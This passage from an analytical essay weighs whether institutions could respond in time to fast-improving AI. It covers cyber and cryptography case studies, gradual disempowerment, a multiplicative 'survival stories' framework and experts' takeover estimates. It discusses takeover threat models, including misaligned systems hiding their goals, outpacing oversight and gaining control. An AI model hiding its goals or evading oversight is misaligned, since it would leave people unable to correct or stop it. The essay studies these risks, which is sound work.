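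Misaligned systems could also take over after a slow rise in ability, though people would have longer to study weaker versions and fix the problems they found. A sudden rise matters most in scenarios where one system overtakes everyone before anybody can respond. That kind of takeover would be less likely if many systems of similar ability improved together over decades, but the systems might still collectively come to control more than people did.

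Of these scenarios, disempowerment by gradual handover depends least on a fast rise. Nielsen rejects the objection that nobody would give machines so much power, arguing that people already have. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a nuclear counterattack automatically if its leaders were killed. Trading algorithms contributed to a crash in 2010 in which markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. Both examples concern limited tasks, and people remained able to change or remove the systems. The examples are good evidence that people will delegate dangerous decisions, but not that people will lose the ability to take those decisions back.

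Slow change can also be deadly if nothing corrects it. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved a better way to get energy from sunlight, which released oxygen as waste. Nielsen writes that the oxygen very likely poisoned many other forms of life and caused a mass extinction, which must have been like "a slow suffocation". The bacteria had no goal of harming anything, and the organisms that died had no way to notice the problem or agree on what to do about it. People could do both, provided they still had enough control to act.

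## Judging whether institutions could limit the effects in time

Governments, companies and professional bodies often make a technology safer after it is in use. Steam boilers exploded and cars crashed for many years before engineers and lawmakers made them much safer. Critics of the argument from large effects expect institutions to manage AI in the same way. Whether institutions could do this for a superintelligence depends on how much more dangerous AI becomes while people are still working out what to do about it.

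### Why institutions might cope

Weaker systems often cause smaller accidents first, so people may get a warning. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that this and other breaches led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. But a system that hid its goals might give no warning.

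Institutions can also intervene at many points. Suppose an attack has to get past five independent checks, each of which stops half of the attempts that reach it. About 3% of attempts would succeed. But if attackers made 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 96%. And having five checks would be no better than having one if a single trick defeated them all.

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote in an open letter on cyberattacks that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. But they also warned that hospitals, water treatment plants and other organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

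In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call for resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, and for policies that reduce uncertainty about AI. Resilience means making society better able to absorb harm and recover from it, and it doesn't depend on foreseeing each threat. A hospital with offline copies of its records, and staff who can work on paper, can keep treating patients after a cyberattack, a fire or a botched software update. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

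Resilience is a sensible policy for most harms, but less reliable when survival is at stake, because recovery requires survivors and usually some time without further attacks. Unlike a flood, which eventually recedes, a misaligned superintelligence could adapt to each repair and attack again. People also tend to find out whether a defence works only when they need it. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes intelligence agencies as telling executives that having controls was not enough, and that they must be confident the controls would work in a real incident.

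### Comparing the response with the pace of AI

To respond to a danger, people have to notice it, decide what to do, and do it. If this takes T months in total and AI capability doubles every D months, then capability grows during the response by a factor of

2<sup>T/D</sup>

| Time to notice, decide and act | Capability doubles every year | Every six months | Every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
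| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.12 times | 1.26 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 18 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 5 years | 32 times | about 1,000 times | about 1 million times |

If capability doubles every year, it grows about 2.8-fold (1.5 doublings) during an 18-month response. If it doubles every three months, it grows 64-fold (six doublings). METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Doubling the pace squares the growth during a response of fixed length, so 2.8-fold growth becomes eightfold.

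Each number in the table describes the growth in capability that a response will have to withstand by the time it is ready. No particular number means that institutions have failed, because some responses withstand growth better than others. A filter that recognises one model's attacks may be useless against a system 64 times as capable, while a backup disk in a locked cupboard will work about as well as before. Capability should also be measured on the harmful task itself, since a rise in mathematics scores may be a poor guide to how well a system could help someone make a weapon.

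The same calculation applies to defenders who use AI. Suppose that capability doubles every three months and that attackers' tools are six months behind the best. A software company that always uses the newest model has tools four times as capable as the attackers'. A hospital that takes 18 months to adopt a new model is a year behind the attackers, so the attackers' tools are 16 times as capable as the hospital's. Defenders can therefore be ahead overall while many of the places that most need defending are far behind.

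Institutions can save time by deciding in advance how to respond. A fire brigade, for example, doesn't debate whether to answer an alarm. An AI company could likewise promise to stop training if a model failed a certain safety test. If the company kept its promise, this would remove most of the time spent deciding.

### Whether AI could speed up the response

In the "loss of control via speed" argument, the future would probably be bad by human standards if events moved too fast for people to stay continually involved in choosing it. Grace and Young reply that it isn't clear AI will bring very rapid change, and that AI will probably also let people take part at a faster pace.

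The strength of the second reply depends on which parts of the response AI speeds up. Suppose a response takes 18 months, with six months each for noticing, deciding and acting. If AI made noticing and acting ten times as fast, the response would take 7.2 months. If AI capability doubled every three months, AI would become about 5 times as capable during that shorter response, instead of 64 times as capable over 18 months. If the time for decisions were also halved, AI would become about 2.6 times as capable.

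Decisions are probably the hardest part to speed up, because people disagree about what they want and who should bear the burdens. AI could help by summarising the evidence, predicting the consequences of each option and suggesting compromises. People could also let AI systems make the decisions, which would be very fast, but then people would no longer be choosing, and that is the danger raised in the argument.

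### A signature scheme with no users

HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. It was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes an attack on HAWK that researchers found using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key would reduce an attacker's work from 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>64</sup>. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's publication, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

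A day is extremely fast, and it was possible partly because the attack was easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the finder of a full attack like this one can share the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers keys. Anthropic also announced a new attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Green says such results are harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but human experts often still have to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

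The other reason is that nobody was using HAWK, so its designers could withdraw it without replacing anything. The case is good evidence that experts can decide quickly when the facts are clear and acting causes little disruption. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already choosing new ones. Other fields may not have that option. For example, biologists can't replace the human immune system if AI finds a weakness in it.

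### A flaw in most of the web

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, so a flaw in it is a much harder test. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of one. In 2024, a developer first noticed signs of a flaw in how PHP handles running out of memory. Nobody knew how to turn it into an attack, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The security team decided by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

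On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported an attack that let an outsider run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The fix became the foundation's top priority, and the PHP project released it on 21 October, 71 days after the reports. Even if AI capability doubles every three months, it would have doubled less than once in that time. But the response took roughly two years, or about eight doublings at that rate, when measured from the first signs in 2024.

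The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure", and the security team has begun changing its rules so that a majority can decide. AI helped people discover how serious the problem was, but it also gave them more to read. Between July and mid-October, the team worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to help sort reports, but a person still makes every decision and works on every patch.

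Details of the PHP flaw became public about two days early. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and that another company released software containing the fix before the agreed time, which let attackers study the fix. By 26 October, one research laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 internet addresses. Some attacks had worked on decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no widespread success.

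This was a real achievement, and Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits much of it to months of quiet coordination with big web hosts. He also thinks people were lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Getting a fix onto vulnerable systems also takes much longer than publishing it. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive one. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that the PHP project had to patch seven more critical flaws in November, one of which resulted from an incomplete fix in October.

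### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography. They are not publishing their methods.

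The government publicly urged a faster move to the new standards on 2 December, three days before the announcement. Fortunately, those standards already existed, so nobody had to design and test a replacement first, but switching to them still takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. If they need until the end of June, they will finish nearly seven months after the announcement, which is more than two doublings at the fastest rate in the table. These companies have plenty of money and some of the best AI in the world, so many hospitals and local governments will probably take longer.

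The companies are also withholding exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders can't work out how long the whole response has taken. Secrecy also did harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

Secrecy protects people only until someone else makes the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, and OpenAI and Calif reported the same PHP flaw on the same day. Both cases suggest that once AI is good enough to find something, several groups may find it at about the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge this risk in their statement, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs."

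### When the finder is an adversary

In all three cases, someone who wanted the weakness fixed found it and told people who could help, so these successes are not evidence that institutions could cope with an adversary. PHP's developers had 71 days to prepare because Calif and OpenAI warned them. An adversary would have given them no time, and they might have had to work out what the flaw was from the damage it caused. If an adversary finds a weakness and uses it quietly, the case may never appear in a list of examples.

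Friendly researchers could do most of the searching and still not find every dangerous flaw first. If they find 90% of these flaws before an adversary does, the chance that they find all of the next 20 first is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%.

The PHP case provides some evidence about real adversaries. Attackers made their first attempts on 17 October, four days before the fix (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026). Whittaker thinks some skilled attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found them on their own. The security company Dream described a campaign in which a suspected Chinese group combined a PHP flaw with a Linux flaw to take over firewalls (Greig, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, 2026). The attackers used AI and hit about two dozen targets, including sites linked to the US government (Jones, *Palo Alto Networks firewalls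 compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, 2026). According to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (2026), no attack on a WordPress site, one of the most common kinds of website, had succeeded by the end of October.

The known damage was small even though capable attackers were trying, which is mildly reassuring. But a spy who wants to get into a few government servers has little reason to attack millions of websites. The attackers also faced defenders who had been preparing since August, and no attacker was more capable than all the defenders combined.

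### Rules and promises that slipped

The slowest institutions are often the ones with the most power. The European Commission proposed the EU's main AI law, the AI Act, in April 2021. Most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The first of these new dates is 80 months after the proposal. Even if AI capability doubled only once a year, it would grow about 100-fold in that time.

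Extra time may lead to better technical standards, and the EU can also act quickly. The same amendment banned apps that use AI to make fake nude images, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendment came into force. Politicians can agree more easily when a harm is easy to see and has identifiable victims, as this one did, but a danger that might kill everyone could have no victims until it was too late to pass a law.

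Companies can act faster than legislatures, but they can also reverse their decisions faster. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Organisers of a November statement calling the company unsafe cite this decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. A promise to pause saves time by settling the decision in advance, but only if the company doesn't withdraw it before it is needed. A company that pauses alone may also let a less careful competitor take the lead, which is a reasonable objection to pausing alone but makes an agreement among companies more important.

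### Proposals to limit the pace

Slowing AI down and speeding institutions up have the same effect on the response-time test. If capability doubles every three months, it grows 64-fold while an institution takes 18 months to respond. The institution could cut that growth to 2.8-fold by responding in four and a half months. Developers could achieve the same reduction by slowing progress until capability doubled only once a year.

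On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better predictions. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

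Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. Limits on training compute would have a different weakness because, by Kaplan's account, better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress. He wrote that, as a result, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training.

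The companies have not yet agreed on what to measure. They would also need to check each other's figures and bring in developers in other countries, including China. The proposals are evidence that people who run leading AI companies think AI could outpace the safeguards, but much weaker evidence that anyone will slow AI development.

### Whether slow change could weaken institutions

All of this assumes that institutions would keep trying to protect people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that even incremental AI progress, without any openly hostile AI, could erode people's influence over the economy, culture and government until they lost control.

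Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. People can strike, resign, refuse an order or shop elsewhere, so leaders have a reason to consider them even where laws and elections work badly. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions need people less. For example, a general strike would seriously threaten a government that gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, but if that share fell to 5%, the government could probably ignore the strike.

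Losses in one area can cause losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby for rules that help them do it, and a government that depends on taxing those companies has less reason to refuse. Every step could be legal and profitable. The response-time test would miss this because it treats response times as fixed. If fewer and fewer people have the power to act, institutions could respond more slowly even while AI progress stays steady.

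Resilience could erode in the same way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until one critical event triggers a catastrophe. In its example, AI displaces so many workers that people can no longer afford basic necessities. Because no single system would be at fault, much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs.

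Grace and Young give two replies to a closely related argument, that people will lose control by leaving most decisions to more competent AI systems. The first is that people don't usually lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at something, even when it makes many decisions for them. The second is that people avoid being overpowered by companies, which are more competent than any individual. They could do the same with AI systems by keeping track of which ones are trustworthy and making them compete for users. These replies are convincing while people have money to spend and can tell good service from bad, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens once people's work and spending matter much less.

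People who do no paid work can still have political power. Pensioners, for example, are influential in many democracies because they vote, though they also benefit from living among workers who expect to retire one day and want the system to last.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different criticism, that these gradual scenarios all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because mass unemployment could cut the demand that pays for new data centres, or lead voters to elect a government that shuts them down. The process might therefore stop itself, but only if the reaction came while people still had enough power to make it effective.

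Even if the argument is right, people could lose their influence and go on living. The argument also suggests watching whether institutions can still take decisions back from automated systems. California did so with Waymo's cars, but human drivers were still using the freeways. An AI system that ran a country's hospitals or collected its taxes would be much harder to withdraw if the people who used to do that work had gone.

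## Combining the judgements into a chance of survival

Two people can agree about how large, fast and predictable a superintelligence's effects would be and still give very different chances of survival, because they combine those judgements differently. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, offers a framework that readers can fill in with their own numbers.

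### Four ways to survive

The framework starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means able to threaten humanity's survival, so a system might qualify without being a superintelligence. Each premise could be false in two ways, which gives four "survival stories":

| Survival story | How humanity survives | Main difficulty |
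|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming powerful enough | Money and talent keep producing progress |
| Cultural plateau | People ban the research that would make AI powerful enough | Anyone who stops gives rivals an advantage |
| Alignment | The systems' goals give them no reason to destroy humanity | Most goals need resources that people also use |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Fallible people and tools have to work almost perfectly |

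The mathematical results of 2026 make a technical plateau near today's level less likely, though progress could still stall later. Governments would probably agree to a ban only if something frightened them. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents could do this, just as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But governments haven't banned cars, which kill more than a million people a year.

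Alignment in this sense requires only indifference. A system interested only in pure mathematics might leave people alone, but it would be little use to the company that built it. The company would probably keep developing systems until one took more interest in human affairs.

The difficulty of oversight depends on how long it has to work, which in this framework is a few thousand years. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing fatally each year, the total risk would be about 1% over ten years but 63% over a thousand. If the annual risk kept falling, for example by halving every decade, the total would never exceed about 2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk would fall so steadily, because new capabilities would sometimes get ahead of the safeguards, and one bad period could be fatal.

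They also use "destroy" loosely, to cover extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a world where people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover a world where AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of personal freedom. The result is therefore the chance of something broader than extinction but narrower than disempowerment.

### Multiplying the chances of failure

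Humanity survives if any one of the four stories comes true, so destruction requires all four to fail:

P(destruction) = f<sub>1</sub> × f<sub>2</sub> × f<sub>3</sub> × f<sub>4</sub>

Here f<sub>1</sub> is the chance that there is no technical plateau. Each later f is the chance that the next safeguard fails, given that all the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues work through several sets of numbers, shown here as chances of failure:

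| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopeful about alignment | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 21.6% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each safeguard is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, and so gives destruction 6,561 times the probability. (Cappelen and colleagues describe this as a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of survival, which is a slip. The two chances of survival are 34% and 99.99%, about a threefold difference.)

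Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive. To keep the risk of destruction to 5% or less, that person has to give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of working. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a strong commitment, but it only requires giving alignment and oversight an even chance each. The 80% is harder to defend, given how quickly AI is improving and how long a plateau would have to last.

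### When one cause defeats several safeguards

The formula works only if each probability is estimated assuming the earlier safeguards have failed. People often estimate each safeguard's chance of failure separately and multiply the results. This treats the failures as independent, which usually makes catastrophe look too unlikely.

A very fast rise in capability shows why. It would give governments less time to agree on a ban, researchers less time to learn from weaker systems, and overseers less time to notice a problem. Suppose the chance of such a rise is 50%. If it happens, each of the four safeguards fails 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, each fails 10% of the time. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying four of those gives 6.25%. The correct answer is the average of the two cases:

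0.5 × 65.61% + 0.5 × 0.01% = 32.8%

The naive calculation is too low by a factor of five because it ignores that each failure is evidence of a fast rise. If there is no technical plateau, a fast rise is 90% likely, so the chance that no ban holds is 82% instead of 50%. Given the earlier failures, the chances that alignment and oversight fail rise to 89% and 90%. Multiplying 50%, 82%, 89% and 90% gives 32.8% again.

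Splitting the safeguards more finely makes the error worse. Someone who divided the four into eight and gave each a 50% chance of failing would calculate a 0.4% chance that all eight fail, though the world would be no safer.

Sometimes one failure makes the next less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody halts the research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. If the technology had failed in 2030, the shock might have led to a ban. When people learn from failures in this way, multiplying the separate probabilities of failure overstates the chance of catastrophe. But learning takes time, so it would probably help least if AI capability were rising very fast.

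### When several routes are really one

People who list ways AI could cause a disaster can make the opposite mistake of counting overlapping routes as independent. Grace and Young warn that their ten arguments often don't describe independent scenarios. Some use different concepts to describe the same path to the same catastrophe. Another, about expert opinion, doesn't describe a route to disaster.

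Suppose a reader gives each of ten routes to disaster a 5% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. If all ten are the same event under different names, the chance is 5%. The routes could also be distinct but all require a fast rise in capability. If that rise has a 10% chance, and each route then leads to disaster half the time, each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one happens can't exceed 10%.

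The shared cause makes the disasters tend to happen together, which lowers the total chance that at least one occurs. With the safeguards, a shared cause raised the total risk because it made them more likely to all fail together. One way to avoid double counting is to ask whether each new route could still lead to disaster if people had blocked all the earlier ones.

### Christiano's estimates

Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, gave two estimates that November of the risk of an AI takeover. In his interview with Patel, where he spoke as a private citizen, he put it at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that a week earlier, in the opening talk of the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said the chance of a takeover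 within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) describes the condition as AI laboratories failing to take proactive steps.

Together, the two figures imply that the risk rises after the first year. With a 10% risk in that year, there is a 90% chance of reaching the second without a takeover. If the risk is then h in each of the next two years,

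0.9 × (1 − h)<sup>2</sup> = 0.5

so h is about 25%. But the two estimates have different conditions. At full speed, the first year's risk would be higher than 10%. If it were 20%, the next two years would need a risk of only about 21% each to reach the same total.

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals "call the shots", and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it's reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but he doesn't equate a takeover with extinction. If the chance of a takeover is 50% and one takeover in five would kill everyone, the chance of extinction is 10%. If four in five would, it is 40%.

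He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). This could be true even if the probability were below 50%, because the most likely cause of death only has to be likelier than any other single cause. Cancer, the leading cause in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths there.

People easily lose the time periods and conditions attached to such estimates when they repeat them. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, applies the coin toss to "the next year or so". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes an Anthropic researcher's estimate for "the next decade" and then restates it as an estimate for 2030.

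### Other estimates

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, though the deaths could come later. He claims no precision and says the figure reflects how many basic disagreements about AI remain unresolved, so it is more an expression of uncertainty than a calculation.

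Several other researchers gave figures that autumn. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, but added that it "depends on what we do next", according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) also reports the estimate from Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whom Shendruk quotes. Neel Nanda of DeepMind estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

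Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collects estimates of the probability of "doom", which some people use to mean extinction and others use to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. The estimates range from 99.99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Geoffrey Hinton, who gives 10% to 20%, says that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

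Surveys mostly give lower figures than these:

| Group | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on existential risk in general, late 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

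The first row comes from a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Shendruk reports that 4.75% was the highest median of any group, though answers within nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%. Grace and Young put the medians of various expert groups at 0.4% to 5%. The 59 people behind the 25% in the last row work in a field that attracts people who already think the risk is high, so that figure doesn't show that experts as a whole have become more worried.

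The wording of the questions also affects the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed a doomer's perspective. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers agree that answers are sensitive to framing, and say this is why they use several framings and report the differences. Wording alone changed the share of researchers who gave more than 10% by about ten percentage points. Small differences between surveys are therefore meaningless, but the effect is far too small to account for the researchers' concern.

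Newer surveys often measure something other than the chance of extinction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could favour that while putting the chance of extinction at 2%. Scribner cites an expert survey on catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030, with figures of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks and weapons. Many of those disasters would not come close to killing everyone. Adding the two figures would also count some disasters twice, because a cyberattack may well involve a dangerous capability.

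### What the sceptics' objection supports

Shendruk calls these probabilities hunches with a percent sign. A rain forecast is based on physics and long records, but there is no record of AI-caused extinctions to learn from. She quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. She adds that combining many baseless numbers produces another baseless number. Grace and Young say they know of no group that has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

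This is a good reason not to treat any of the figures as a measurement, or to give one extra weight because its author is famous. But it counts as much against an estimate of 0.1% as against one of 50%, so it doesn't show that the risk is low. Superforecasters' poor record on AI progress is another reason to be cautious about low estimates that depend on slow progress, though it has little bearing on estimates that depend on AI systems treating people well.

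People who refuse to name a probability still have to decide whether to slow AI development, and their decision will depend on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Writing the numbers down at least lets others see which assumption produced the answer.

### Two readers compared

Suppose two readers, Anna and Ben, estimate the chance of permanent disempowerment before 2050. Anna accepts the case for gradual deployment, so she expects people to have years of experience with each generation of AI before they depend on the next, and institutions to use that time. Ben expects the most capable systems to gain influence before anyone outside the laboratories has learned much about them. Both give a 90% chance that AI will become powerful enough to take control, because the case for gradual deployment is about what happens after that.

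An AI that ruled forever would count as a failure of alignment even if it were kind, because the question is about disempowerment. The figures are invented, and each is the chance that a safeguard fails if those above it have failed.

| Safeguard | Anna | Ben | Anna's total if she adopts only this figure of Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 90% | 7.6% |
| Cultural plateau | 70% | 90% | 9.7% |
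| Alignment | 40% | 60% | 11.3% |
| Oversight | 30% | 80% | 20.2% |
| **Chance of disempowerment** | **7.6%** | **38.9%** | |

Ben's total is about five times Anna's, and oversight accounts for more of the difference than any other factor. Raising a factor from 30% to 80% multiplies the result by 2.7, while raising one from 70% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.3. An optimist should therefore check most carefully the safeguard they consider least likely to fail, because a small error there has the largest effect. For example, the result doubles if that safeguard's chance of failure is 20% instead of 10%.

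Gradual deployment also supports Anna's figure for oversight less than it supports her other figures. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks wouldn't help people oversee a new system inside a laboratory if the system's capability doubled several times while they were responding to a problem. If Anna came to expect that, she might adopt Ben's 80% for oversight and keep her other figures. Her total would then rise to 20.2%, even though she still expected AI to spread just as slowly.

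Someone who thinks Anna and Ben equally likely to be right should average their totals, which gives 23.2%. Averaging their figures for each safeguard and then multiplying gives a lower figure, 19.8%, because it ignores the link between the failures.

To get from disempowerment to extinction, Anna and Ben must also judge what AI systems would do with people who could no longer stop them. If both think 30% of such takeovers would end in extinction by 2050, Anna's estimate of the chance of extinction is 2.3% and Ben's is 11.7%, so their estimates of the chance of survival are 97.7% and 88.3%. These figures leave out the risk that people use an obedient AI to kill everyone, which needs a separate estimate. Adding one percentage point for that risk would raise Anna's estimate of extinction by nearly half, but Ben's by less than a tenth.

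The 30% is the least certain number in the calculation. If the figure could be anywhere from 5% to 90%, it can change the chance of extinction 18-fold, while the disagreement about deployment changes it only fivefold. Anna would put the chance of extinction at 6.8% if she used 90%, and Ben would put it at 1.9% if he used 5%. Ben could therefore be far more worried than Anna about losing control and still think people more likely to survive.
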